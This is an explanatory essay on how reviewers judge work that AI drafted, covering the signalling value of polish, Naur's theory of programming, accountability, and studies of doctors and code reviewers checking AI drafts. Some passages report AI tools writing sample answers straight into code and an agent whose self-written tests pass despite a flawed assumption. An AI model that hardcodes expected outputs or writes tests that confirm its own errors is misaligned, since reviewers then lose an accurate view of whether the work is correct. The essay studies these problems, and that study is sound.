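# Whose judgment a reviewer checks when AI drafted the work

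## What a reviewer infers from a piece of work

A reviewer examines a finished piece of work that someone else made, before anyone relies on it. Programmers read each other's code changes before the changes enter a shared program. Journals send manuscripts to referees, and senior auditors go through the working papers behind an opinion on a company's accounts. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, assessors read a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

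An artifact is the work under review, such as code, a manuscript or a safety case, and it moves along a review chain. A drafter writes it, and a submitter puts it forward under their own name. A reviewer checks it and asks for changes. An approver, who may read little beyond the reviewer's comments, then merges the code, accepts the paper or lets the system run. The drafter and the submitter used to be the same person or close colleagues, so a reviewer who found the work careful could assume that a careful person was responsible for it. That assumption is much less safe now that large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can do the drafting.

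### Artifact, reasoning and process

In an invented example, a code change makes an online shop's program retry a failed card payment up to three times. A reviewer can check the artifact itself by running the code and looking for a case in which the customer pays twice. The reviewer can also check the reasoning by asking why the limit is three and why the program retries a card that the bank has refused. To check the process, the reviewer can find out who or what wrote the change, which tests the submitter ran and who has read it. A good result on one check doesn't guarantee a good result on another, since code may be correct even if nobody can explain its choices, and a well-reasoned change may still contain a typing error.

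In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) distinguish a software change's correctness from its reviewability, meaning whether it comes with enough context, evidence and human engagement for a reviewer to spend effort well. An unfinished change with its aim and doubts written out can be easier to review than a correct one with no stated rationale. When the rationale, testing or an owner is missing, the reviewer has to make up for it. Rahman and colleagues, who surveyed programmers on the subject, call this extra work "reviewability debt".

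The process behind a text includes both how it was written and how it was checked, and *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (2026) proposes labeling the two separately. Its scale for checking has five steps, from no revision through automated tools, partial human reading, and full human reading to independent validation. A person may have read a model's section line by line even if nobody checked the sections that people wrote.

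Reviewers rarely examine all of this directly. Reading takes less effort than questioning the author or reconstructing the work, so they infer the reasoning and process from the finished piece. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) describes this habit in academic publishing, where reviewers treated a polished manuscript as proof of work, taking clear prose as a sign of clear thought and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. Kostakos thinks this did no harm while writing well took a lot of effort.

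### Whose judgment an AI draft carries

Suppose a model wrote the payment change. At least four judgments might lie behind the number three. The model may have chosen it, perhaps because three is common in its training data. The person instructing the model may have specified it, or may have asked only for a more reliable checkout. The submitter may have compared three with one and five before accepting the draft, or may have checked only that the tests passed. An earlier reviewer may have approved the change after looking only for security holes, and a later one may assume that approval covers everything. The code looks the same in every case, so it is unclear whom the reviewer should ask about the number. If a human had drafted the change, the reviewer could at least ask the person who chose it.

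Accepting a draft can take as much judgment as writing one. An engineer who reads a model's draft, tries to break it and throws away two earlier versions has arguably thought harder than one who typed a familiar pattern by hand. But the reviewer may receive the same text from both, and from a third engineer who submitted the model's draft without opening it.

Instructions also leave gaps, and their effects accumulate. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an AI secretary that turns down meetings for a professor who heads a research group. Each refusal has a good reason, such as a slot already taken, but over a week the refusals fall disproportionately on students, who tend to ask at short notice. The professor cares about supervising students and would have rejected that pattern on sight. A long model-drafted code change or safety case can hold hundreds of small choices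 like these. Even if a reviewer finds each one defensible, that doesn't show that anyone decided on the overall result.

### What polish is worth as evidence

Polish used to help a reviewer judge whether submitters understood their work, but AI can remove that signal. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 of every 100 submitters understand their work, and that 90% of those who understand it hand in something polished, compared with 30% of those who don't. The reviewer then sees 54 polished pieces from people who understand their work and 12 from people who don't, so polish raises the reviewer's confidence that a submitter understands the work from 60% to 54/66, or 82%. If AI raises the rate of polish among those who don't understand their work to 90% as well, the reviewer's confidence after seeing a polished piece stays at 60%.

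| Out of 100 submissions | Polished, before AI | Polished, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| From the 60 who understand | 54 | 54 |
| From the 40 who do not | 12 | 36 |
| Chance that a polished piece has a submitter who understands it | 54/66 = 82% | 54/90 = 60% |

After seeing a polished piece, the reviewer can still put only a 60% chance on the person having understood it, the same as before opening the file. Roughness no longer helps the reviewer judge this either. Before AI, only 6 of the 34 unpolished pieces, about 18%, came from people who understood them, so a messy submission was a useful warning. With AI, 6 of the 10 unpolished pieces do, which matches the 60% rate for all submissions.

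Equal polish is the extreme case. In *Undermining Mental Proof*, Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024) use the term "mental proof" for an observable act that certifies an unobservable fact about someone's mind. An act can serve as such a proof when it is harder for people who lack the quality in question. If AI makes the act as easy for them as for everyone else, it no longer provides evidence of that quality. If AI halves the effort for everybody, some of the difference remains, and the act still provides some evidence. In the example, if the rate of polished work among those who do not understand rose from 30% to 60%, a polished piece would still raise the reviewer's confidence to 69%.

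The reviewer's starting estimate may also change. Kostakos points out that one person with AI can now produce, in a couple of days, more passable papers than a conference subcommittee has time to read in a whole reviewing round. If the 40 people who do not understand their work each submit twice, only 60 of the 140 submissions come from people who do understand theirs. A reviewer who learns nothing from polish should then start at 43% and stay there.

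This loss also affects people who don't use AI, since someone who wrote every word by hand gets the same 60% as everyone else. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) observe in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* that the availability of AI can weaken a text as evidence about its author, even if the author did not use it.

One response is for reviewers to mostly ignore the prose, as Kostakos proposes. Treude, Poskitt and Hoda (2026), in *Rethinking Artifact Evaluation for Software Engineering in the Age of Generative AI*, want reviewers to give more of their attention to the code and data behind a paper. This makes sense when the substance of the work lies outside the prose, but it helps less when a model also wrote the code.

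### Hiring when writing becomes cheap

In *Making Talk Cheap*, the economists Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured a similar loss on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

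Their model builds on the economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling. A worker knows their own ability, *a*, and the lowest pay, *c*, at which the job is worth taking. The worker chooses a bid, *b*, and an amount of effort, *e*, to put into the proposal, so as to maximise

P(*b*, *e*) × (*b* − *c*) − *e*² / (2 exp(*a*))

where P is the chance of getting the job. The last term is the cost of effort, which the worker pays whether or not the employer says yes, and which is lower for the able. Effort produces a signal, roughly how well the proposal fits the particular job, but with noise, since a hard-working applicant may still write a clumsy proposal. Employers see the signal and not the effort or the ability. Because able workers find it worth their while to make more effort, their signals run higher on average, and employers can infer ability from them, imperfectly.

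To test this, Galdin and Silbert had a language model score each proposal from 0 to 18, mostly for evidence that the applicant had read and understood the job post. They measured effort by the time between opening the post and applying. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by about $26, for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent more time tended to write better proposals and, once hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In applications from spring and summer 2024, the same improvement in a proposal helped only as much as cutting the bid by about $15, and proposal quality no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool scored 11.9 on average, against 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT, and those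 that took more time tended to score lower.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of losing the signal from everything else that AI changed, so Galdin and Silbert also simulated the pre-ChatGPT market without the signal. In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Other information doesn't replace the signal, because reputation, country and similar characteristics explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able workers also tend to need somewhat higher pay, which counts against them when hiring depends more on price.

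The simulation is a limiting case in which writing carries no information, whereas employers in 2024 still gave it some weight. Workers' "ability" in the simulation is estimated from how much effort they chose to make. Employers come out almost unharmed because average pay falls by about 5%, but reviewers get no similar compensation for relying on a weak safety case. Freelancers also write proposals to persuade, and Galdin and Silbert expect easier writing to help where people write to inform. A submitter who uses an AI model to describe a change more clearly may be writing to inform.

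### Two checks that become one

AI drafting can also remove a round of checking before review. Suppose a draft contains ten flaws. If a careful submitter removes six and the reviewer catches half of the remaining four, two get through. If the submitter accepts the draft unread, the process still formally includes a submitter and a reviewer, but the reviewer faces all ten flaws, catches half, and lets five through. Even this count relies on the generous assumption that the reviewer's catch rate stays the same, which experimenters have begun to test with polished drafts.

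Submitters used to do some of their checking as they wrote. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour distinguish text as evidence of thinking from writing as a cause of thinking. A judge who must set out reasons, for instance, may deliberate more carefully while writing them. A submitter who has AI draft the work misses that thinking, unless they make up for it by reading the draft closely.

A fair objection to the arithmetic is that a model's draft may start with fewer flaws than a person's. If it starts with four and the reviewer catches half, two remain, as before. If it starts with three, the unread draft ends up with fewer flaws than the person's. This may well be true of routine, familiar changes, and the missing check may leave no extra flaws in them. But the reviewer does not know how many flaws the draft started with and cannot judge this well from its polish.

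Even when both chains leave two flaws in the code, the one with the careful submitter includes someone who can explain the code and change it safely when a flaw surfaces a year later or the shop wants to take a new kind of card. The other chain may include nobody who can do this. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour worry that institutions will stop asking for such a person only because they find it too hard to tell whether the thinking took place. Institutions would then judge the output alone and come to believe that the thinking was never needed.

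### Naur on what the programmer knows

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the primary product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory in this sense can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the world and why it is written as it is. The programmer can also see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and so where the change belongs.

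Naur's main case concerns a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. One group had written it, and a second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the annotated program text, extensive design notes and the first group's advice. Yet in several major cases they proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length, and that would have wrecked the compiler's structure. The first group saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's guidance. About ten years later, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

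Naur notes that a programmer can usually make a given modification in many ways that all behave correctly, and that only someone with the theory of the program can tell which ones fit it and which are patches. A reviewer who checks only the code may therefore approve one patch after another. Naur calls a program alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes, and dead once that team dissolves, even if the program still runs. If a model drafts a program and nobody studies it, no team ever had its theory, so by his standard it was never alive.

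Recent writers on AI coding dispute the premise. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues, contrary to Naur, that a program's theory has to exist outside minds, because coding agents (AI systems that write and change programs on their own) retain nothing from one session to the next. It places the theory mainly in the code, where people can at least inspect and run it. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) holds that well-written natural language can convey a program's theory.

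Naur's evidence is thin by present standards. Besides the compiler, he offers one other case, an industrial monitoring system of some 200,000 lines whose long-serving maintainers could clear up problems that defeated other programmers with full documentation. He also overstates his claim. He calls rebuilding a theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", then allows that reviving a dead program takes a lot of work and may yield a theory different from the original. The milder claim is easier to defend, and it is enough here. Someone who did not write a program can come to understand it with effort, and the submitter of an AI draft may or may not have made that effort. Better documentation reduces the effort needed but does not show that the submitter made it.

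### Accountability and answerability

From here on, accountability means bearing the consequences if the work is wrong. Answerability means being able to explain and defend the choices in the work when asked.

Much of the literature treats answerability as part of accountability. The political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 definition of accountability, which *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) describes as widely used, requires an actor to explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) lists answerability as one element of accountability. Philosophers more often separate the two. David Shoemaker's account of moral responsibility, which *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) applies to AI,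 distinguishes them. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* defines answerability as an obligation to justify and explain, which a person can have without deserving blame.

The separation between being accountable and being answerable matters in practice when AI drafts the work, because someone can become accountable for a draft just by signing it, without the understanding to answer for it. Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) make this point in *greCAPTCHA* about the declarations that journals ask authors to sign, which record that an author accepts responsibility but give no evidence of the understanding needed to carry it.

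A reviewer can paste the payment code into a chatbot, ask why it retries three times, and get a fluent reply. If the model kept nothing from the session in which it wrote the code, its reply is based on a new reading of the code. That may help the reviewer understand the code, but it is weak evidence of why the code was written that way. The model also will not bear the consequences if the reply is wrong. Still, *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* suggests that people may come to see a system that explains its decisions as answerable for them, and warns that responsibility may shift from people to algorithms as a result.

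Questioning the submitter is more informative. Wojtowicz and DeDeo borrow an observation from cryptography that a written proof has to answer every possible question in advance, whereas an examiner in an exchange can probe where it matters. Payan and colleagues built a test on this principle. An AI system generates questions about a manuscript, for example about the unstated reason for a design choice or a condition under which the method would fail. Thirty-one researchers each took the test on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar one, with eight questions and 15 minutes for each. The scores separated own from unfamiliar papers with an AUC of 0.90, meaning a randomly chosen score on an own paper would be higher than a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. Participants thought probing questions about minor details gave better evidence than questions about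 a paper's overall significance.

A good score shows that an author can check the work, but Payan and colleagues note that it does not show the author did so. An expert who had no part in a paper might also do well. The experiment compared people's own papers with strangers' papers, so it does not show how well a submitter would score if they had skimmed a model's draft, prepared for an hour and put their name on it.

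## Experiments on reviewing AI-written drafts

The earlier ten-flaw calculation holds only if a reviewer catches half the flaws however well the draft reads. Experimenters can test this by planting errors in a draft, asking people to review it and counting the errors they miss. They can also test whether people find more errors when they know a model wrote the draft, and how many errors experts miss in drafts that will go out under their own names.

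### The same flaws in cleaner prose

Atlassian, a workplace software company, recruited 950 full-time office workers for an experiment and analyzed the answers of 903 after discarding suspicious responses. Each person read one version of a colleague's proposal to reduce requests to the IT department by building a self-help website. The proposal had two deliberate flaws. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by site visits instead of by the drop in requests. One group read an unpolished version, another read a version that AI had tidied into business prose, and a third read the tidied version with the words "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

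Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely to point out the missing adoption plan than readers of the unpolished one, and 15% less likely to point out the wrong measure of success. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback. A similar drop would lower the catch rate of the reviewer in the earlier example from 50% to about 40%, so the reviewer would miss six of the ten flaws instead of five.

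These percentages are relative, and Atlassian's write-up does not give the share of readers who found each flaw. A 22% drop could mean a fall from 80% to 62%, which would worry anyone who relies on review. It could also mean a fall from 20% to 16%, in which case most readers were missing the flaw before AI was involved.

People spent 62% more time reviewing the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, yet they found less. This is evidence against the explanation that they skimmed it because it looked finished. The business phrasing may have distracted them from the plan itself. They may also have thought it was too late to criticize. About 37% rated the polished draft as highly finalized, 2.5 times the rate for the unpolished one, and 64% thought its author had put in a lot of effort.

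With the "Early Draft" label, the share who rated the draft highly finalized fell to 21%, and willingness to criticize returned to its level for the unpolished version. Atlassian concludes that the label almost entirely removes the effect of polish, but it gives no figure for how many flaws readers of the labeled version found. The request for feedback may also have contributed, since no group saw the label without it. The label did not tell readers that AI had worked on the text, so this result is not evidence that disclosing AI use helps reviewers.

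Managers and people aged 46 or over found the flaws about as often whether or not the work was polished, but entry-level staff and people under 30 found them far less often when it was. This is reassuring for organizations where senior people do the reviewing, although Atlassian does not give the size of these groups or the uncertainty in their results. The experiment also had no version polished by a human editor. A good editor might have hidden the flaws just as well, and AI may only have made that polish available to anyone in seconds.

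### Telling reviewers that a model wrote the code

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether people review code differently when told that AI wrote it. They gave 28 people from a university community three small programs to check and repair: a path-finding puzzle, a calculator and a zoo management system. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make mistakes, which left 12 bugs. They told 14 participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other 14 nothing about its origin. Participants had 20 minutes for each program and could run the code, step through it with a debugger and ask Copilot for help, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

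The informed group fixed 57.7% of the 12 bugs, compared with 44.6% for the uninformed group. If the information made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. Informed participants also reported more effort and spent longer with their eyes fixed on the material, about 254 seconds per task compared with 207. They searched for related pieces of code more often, 4.6 times per task compared with 2.8, though the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.078).

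Of the 14 participants who were not told that a model wrote the code, 11 said afterwards that they had not realized it. Many participants praised the code's style and readability, and some found its names and comments better than a typical programmer's. But Copilot had also made odd errors, such as giving lions feathers and writing the sample answers to the path-finding puzzle straight into the program instead of computing them. One participant thought those fixed numbers had some special meaning. That is a sensible guess about a human's code, because programmers usually have a reason for an odd choice, but it wastes time when there was no reason. People who know that a model wrote the code can drop the guess sooner.

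But closer checking may not explain the whole advantage. The informed group used Copilot almost twice as often (11.2 times per task against 6.1, p = 0.093), so the tool may have made some of the repairs for them. Most participants were students, and 12 had only just finished an introductory course in Java, the language of the programs. Every program contained bugs that participants were asked to repair, so the experiment could not show whether informed people also waste effort rewriting good code.

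In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested 385 people and found no such benefit. Each participant reviewed a code change that came with a suggested revision, which they could accept or reject, as programmers do on platforms such as GitHub. The code was either simple or complex, and a label attributed the revision to a human or to an AI. Only some revisions were correct, so the researchers could count wrong acceptances separately from wrong rejections. They needed both counts because a label that only makes people suspicious would reduce wrong acceptances but increase wrong rejections, without improving judgment.

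The label had no statistically supported effect on these decisions. Reviewers accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex, but there was no evidence that the label changed the effect of complexity.

### Why the two results may differ

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compares these experiments with an older one by Huang and colleagues, in which 37 students reviewed code changes attributed to a man, a woman or a machine. The students accepted the machine's changes slightly less often. This does not show that they were better at detecting flaws, since reviewers can also accept fewer changes by rejecting good work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues conclude that the evidence on labels is mixed and depends on the task and on what researchers measure.

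The task probably explains much of the gap between Tang's and Singh's results. Tang's participants had an hour in total and tools for following up a suspicion, so extra effort could lead to more repairs. A reviewer deciding whether to accept one suggestion has much less room to use the knowledge that an AI may have written it, and that knowledge does not reveal a fault that is hard to see.

The labels also differed in how informative they were. In Tang's experiment, Copilot had actually written the code, and it made the kinds of mistakes that participants came to associate with a model, such as poor logic in syntactically sound code. Singh and colleagues assigned the labels experimentally, so a revision marked as AI-written did not necessarily have the faults typical of AI code, and participants who looked for them may not have found any. This design is right for isolating the effect of the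 word "AI", but it may understate the effect of an accurate label when a model's errors follow a pattern.

Tang compared disclosure with silence, while Singh compared an AI label with a human one. This difference may matter less than the timing, because most of Tang's uninformed participants had not realized that AI was involved, which is close to assuming a human author. By 2026 many programmers used AI tools every day, and they may have come to judge a suggestion the same way whether a person or an AI made it.

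Chance is the simplest explanation, because with 14 people in each group, a few strong programmers in the informed group could produce much of the difference that Tang and colleagues found. Singh's sample is almost 14 times as large, so it is the better guide to quick accept-or-reject decisions, though a weaker one to how reviewers work when they have several hours and a debugger to examine a long change. Researchers could settle the question by giving professional reviewers identical faulty code with accurate labels, false labels or no labels, and enough time to test it.

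Even if an AI label helps, the reader still has to work out what to do differently. Atlassian's label came with an explicit request for criticism. A submitter could easily combine a label with such a request by naming the parts that a model drafted and the parts that nobody has checked yet, though people who admit to using AI may face a penalty. Neither code experiment tested a label that specific.

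### Doctors who send what a model drafted

Unlike the participants in these experiments, doctors who use AI to draft replies to patients are accountable for the result. More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, in part by drafting replies to patients' online messages. A doctor then edits and sends the reply, and so is both reviewer and submitter.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary-care doctors from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors: a mistyped drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood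 clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis (a life-threatening complication of diabetes) for a stomach bug.

Each of the 20 doctors reviewed four faulty drafts and on average missed two-thirds of them, so about 53 of the 80 would have reached patients uncorrected. At least 13 doctors missed each error. Only one doctor fixed all four drafts, and only five caught the ketoacidosis. Depending on the draft, 35% to 45% of the doctors sent the faulty reply without any edits.

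At least a fifth of the doctors edited each faulty draft without correcting its error, because for each draft at least 65% missed the error and at most 45% sent the text unedited. They may have softened the tone or added a greeting. A log showing that a doctor edited a draft is therefore poor evidence that the doctor checked its medical content.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant, since people tend to grow complacent as automation becomes more reliable. But some doctors might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft, and the study had no group who wrote their replies from scratch, so there is no way to tell how many of the misses the drafts caused.

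*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a 2026 trial with real patients and a comparison group. Researchers in a children's emergency department randomly assigned 153 patients to receive discharge papers assembled from standard templates or drafted by a language model. They analyzed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors edited 48 of those drafts before signing and left the other ten, or 17%, unchanged.

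The doctors caught some types of error much more often than others. They removed 18 of the 22 statements the model had added without support in the patient's record. The model had expanded 22 medical abbreviations incorrectly, and the doctors caught only six.

| Error in the AI draft | Chances to catch it | Got through |
|---|---|---|
| Four planted errors in patient messages, 20 doctors | 80 | about 53 (67%) |
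| Unsupported statements in discharge papers | 22 | 4 (18%) |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviations in discharge papers | 22 | 16 (73%) |

A doctor who has just examined a child is likely to notice a symptom in the draft note that the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder to notice, because a doctor who knows what the note meant may read the right phrase into it. Missing information is harder still to notice. *For the record*, a review of AI tools that turn consultations into notes, explains that the reader has to recognize something that is absent. The ketoacidosis reply, for example, gave generic advice about stomach viruses and left out the warning that mattered.

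Some errors got through in the emergency department, but the researchers rated no discrepancy in the final medical records as seriously consequential in any of the 117 cases. Families understood their instructions about equally well in both groups. Still, finding no serious error in 58 AI-assisted cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, and the trial covered only one department. Yesil recommends that hospitals compare each unedited draft with the signed version and look for errors that remain in both, because a count of edits includes only what the doctor noticed.

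### When the reviewed draft is still the better document

A reviewer can miss many errors and still sign a better document than they would have written alone. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* (Takayama, Sado and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in the eye department of Kyoto University Hospital. The researchers randomly assigned 21 doctors, 17 of whom finished, to write from scratch or to edit a model's drafts. Each doctor produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for six invented patients. Specialists who did not know how each document was produced rated the edited drafts above the documents written from scratch in most respects, and rated the unedited drafts lowest, so the doctors' editing clearly improved the drafts. Whether working from drafts saved time is unclear. Doctors with drafts spent about a minute less on each summary and almost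 a minute more on each referral letter, and with so few participants both differences could be due to chance.

Editing can also make a draft less complete. In a study summarized in JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal, six emergency doctors in South Korea wrote notes by hand for 50 patient cases and then edited AI drafts. On a five-point scale, assessors gave the edited drafts 4.38 for correctness and the handwritten notes 4.20. But the edited drafts scored 4.23 for completeness and the unedited drafts 4.34, so the doctors had apparently cut material that the assessors wanted to keep.

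A larger comparison supports the objection that a model's draft may start with fewer flaws than a person's. In Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, 12 doctors assessed summaries of 1,294 real hospital stays without knowing which ones AI had written. They approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

These results deserve some weight, but they rest on readers' opinions of the documents. If polish hides flaws from doctors as it did from many of Atlassian's readers, doctors may approve a fluent summary partly because its errors are harder to see. The expert ratings in Kyoto and South Korea could have the same problem, though specialists who check a summary against the patient's record are less likely to be misled. Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem because the experimenter knows the errors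 in advance. The best test would plant the same traps in the patients' records, have some doctors write from scratch and others edit AI drafts, and count the errors in what each group signs.

Simulations also differ from hospital work because every doctor is asked to start from the draft, whereas clinicians in practice can ignore it. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 Dutch-speaking clinicians sent 919 replies over 16 weeks. They started 42% of the replies from a blank page, and only 227, about a quarter, kept more than a tenth of the model's text. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that 75 healthcare professionals at a large health system in New York used 19.4% of the drafts between October 2023 and August 2024. Use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital's staff improved the prompts.

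Errors in a draft that a clinician ignores cannot reach the patient, so the miss rates from simulations overstate how many errors reached patients in hospitals like these. The gap may narrow as drafts improve, because clinicians will have less reason to write from scratch and, if Biro and colleagues are right about complacency, will read the drafts less carefully.

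## Reviewing AI-authored pull requests

A doctor who edits a drafted reply is often the last person to check it. Software teams usually want a second person to check each change, and they do this through a pull request, a proposal to merge code changes into a shared program. The pull request shows the changed lines (the diff), a description of the change and the automated test results. Reviewers and the submitter discuss the change there before someone merges or rejects it.

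Reviewers rarely have time to work through every line, so they decide how closely to look partly from what they know about the submitter. Rahman and colleagues at the University of Saskatchewan asked 239 software practitioners from 31 countries what shapes their initial trust in a human-written change. The author's track record came first, at 77.9%, followed by the author's familiarity with the part of the program being changed, at 72.5%. When the logic is difficult, 70.9% ask the author to clarify it, and 52.6% use trust in the author's reasoning as one way to verify it. These habits make sense when the person who submits the code also worked it out.

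### From prompt to merge

Suppose an engineer at the invented online shop asks a coding agent to make the checkout more reliable. The engineer first exercises judgment in deciding that failed payments are worth fixing and how much to specify. The agent finds the payment code, chooses three retries, writes the change and two new tests, and opens a pull request with a tidy description. The engineer can exercise judgment again by reading the diff before colleagues see it, but may skip this.

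The automated tests run next. The shop's older tests reflect some human judgment, because someone once decided what the checkout must do. The agent's two new tests reflect only the agent's view of what it must do, unless someone reads them. A second model may then comment on the diff, and the agent may revise the code in response, with no person involved.

A colleague now decides whether the request deserves an hour of attention, reads it, and perhaps asks why the limit is three. The engineer may know, or may ask the agent and paste back its answer. Finally, someone merges the change. People exercise judgment at each of these points if the engineer and the colleague are both careful. But the tests also pass when neither is careful and one person just types a sentence and later presses the merge button.

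### What reviewers say they require

Rahman and colleagues asked each respondent matching questions about changes by human developers and changes mostly generated by AI, to find out whether reviewers treat them differently. Almost half of the respondents had already reviewed more than 40 AI-authored pull requests. Of the respondents, 64.9% reported less initial trust in AI-authored changes than in human-authored ones, 24.3% reported the same and 10.9% reported more. Their answers about when to approve, block or pause also differed between the two kinds of change.

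| Reviewer's answer | Human-authored change | AI-authored change |
|---|---|---|
| My own reasoning through the critical cases is enough to approve | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Tests of the risky behavior are enough to approve | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| I block approval while a doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| I approve and write the doubt down | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| I pause when ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |
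| I pause when tests are missing or weak | 47.7% | 46.9% |

Fewer reviewers accepted tests as a reason to approve AI-authored changes, yet more said they run or inspect tests when checking them (65.0% compared with 52.1%). This makes sense if the agent also wrote the tests. If an agent writes payment code on the false assumption that a bank never takes the money after reporting an error, it will probably build the same mistake into its test, and the test will pass even though the customer pays twice. Running that test may still help a reviewer explore the code, but a passing result is a poor reason to approve the change.

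Reviewers pause over weak tests about equally often whether a person or AI wrote the code, but they pause over unclear ownership twice as often when AI wrote it. Few wanted submitters to name a maintenance owner up front (13.8% for human-authored changes and 12.6% for AI-authored ones). The share who wanted the statement "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16.3% for human-authored changes to 33.9% for AI-authored ones. These choices suggest that reviewers' concern about ownership is more about having someone answerable than having someone to hold accountable, in the terms used earlier.

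Reviewers also seem unsure that the prompter, the person who instructed the agent, can explain the agent's code. Only 50.0% would ask the prompter to clarify difficult logic, compared with 70.9% who would ask a human author. The share who rewrite part of the logic themselves to check it rises from 11.1% for human-authored pull requests to 20.5% for AI-authored ones.

### Reviewability debt

In a second paper from the same survey, Rahman and colleagues examine reviewability debt, the extra work that a poorly explained or untested change leaves to its reviewer. If the shop's engineer spends a minute on the prompt and a colleague spends an hour finding out whether three retries are safe, the colleague's hour is reviewability debt. Unlike technical debt, the more familiar term for shortcuts that make later changes harder, reviewability debt takes up time during the review itself.

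Even when all the automated tests had passed, respondents were less likely to say they would accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it. For documentation, the share likely to accept fell from 85.4% with a human author to 66.9% with AI. For refactors, which reorganize code without changing what it does, it fell from 52.3% to 19.7%. Tests can show that a refactor preserved the behavior they cover, but the submitter also promises that no other behavior changed. Reviewers may take some of that promise on trust from an author they know.

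Many reviewers put off reviews to protect their time. For AI-authored changes, 64.9% do so when the description is vague or generic, and 41.8% first want evidence that a known human will maintain the code. With newcomers, they look for engagement in the review itself. A professional response to the first comments matters a lot to 82.4%, compared with 23.4% for an active GitHub profile. This preference is reasonable, although a contributor can paste a reviewer's question into a chatbot as easily as the original request. One respondent described the standard as "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". Some projects now include similar demands in their contribution rules.

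These figures are all self-reported, and the survey's design may exaggerate the differences. Respondents always saw the question about human authors first, with the AI version on the same page, so they could easily tell that the researchers were comparing the two. They also had to imagine each kind of change, and may have pictured larger or worse changes from AI. Experiments that vary only what reviewers know about a change's origin have found less consistent effects. Still, 50.2% of respondents gave the same reason for approving in both cases, so they did not simply mark AI down throughout.

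### Author or reviewer

In actual pull request records, review appears less strict than these answers suggest. For *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), Agarwal, Miller and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University collected the histories of 2,860 public GitHub projects that had both human-authored and agent-authored pull requests. They identified agents from account names, branch names and similar traces, so they probably missed some AI use. They sorted the merged requests by which people took part in the review.

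| People who took part in reviewing a merged change | Human-authored | Agent-authored |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.5% | 34.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 21.5% | 40.1% |
| One other person | 18.7% | 4.6% |
| Several people | 29.3% | 20.8% |

In the table, someone other than the author took part in reviewing 48.0% of human-authored changes and 25.4% of agent-authored ones. The developer who invoked the agent counts as the author. The figures are averages of each project's percentages, so a small project counts as much as a large one.

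But the agent wrote the code, so one could call it the author and treat the developer who invoked it as the first reviewer. The 40.1% would then count as reviewed by someone else, raising the agent-authored total to 65.5%, while the human-authored total stays at 48.0%. By this count, agents' code gets more independent review than people's. Agarwal and colleagues point out this reversal and consider both ways of counting defensible.

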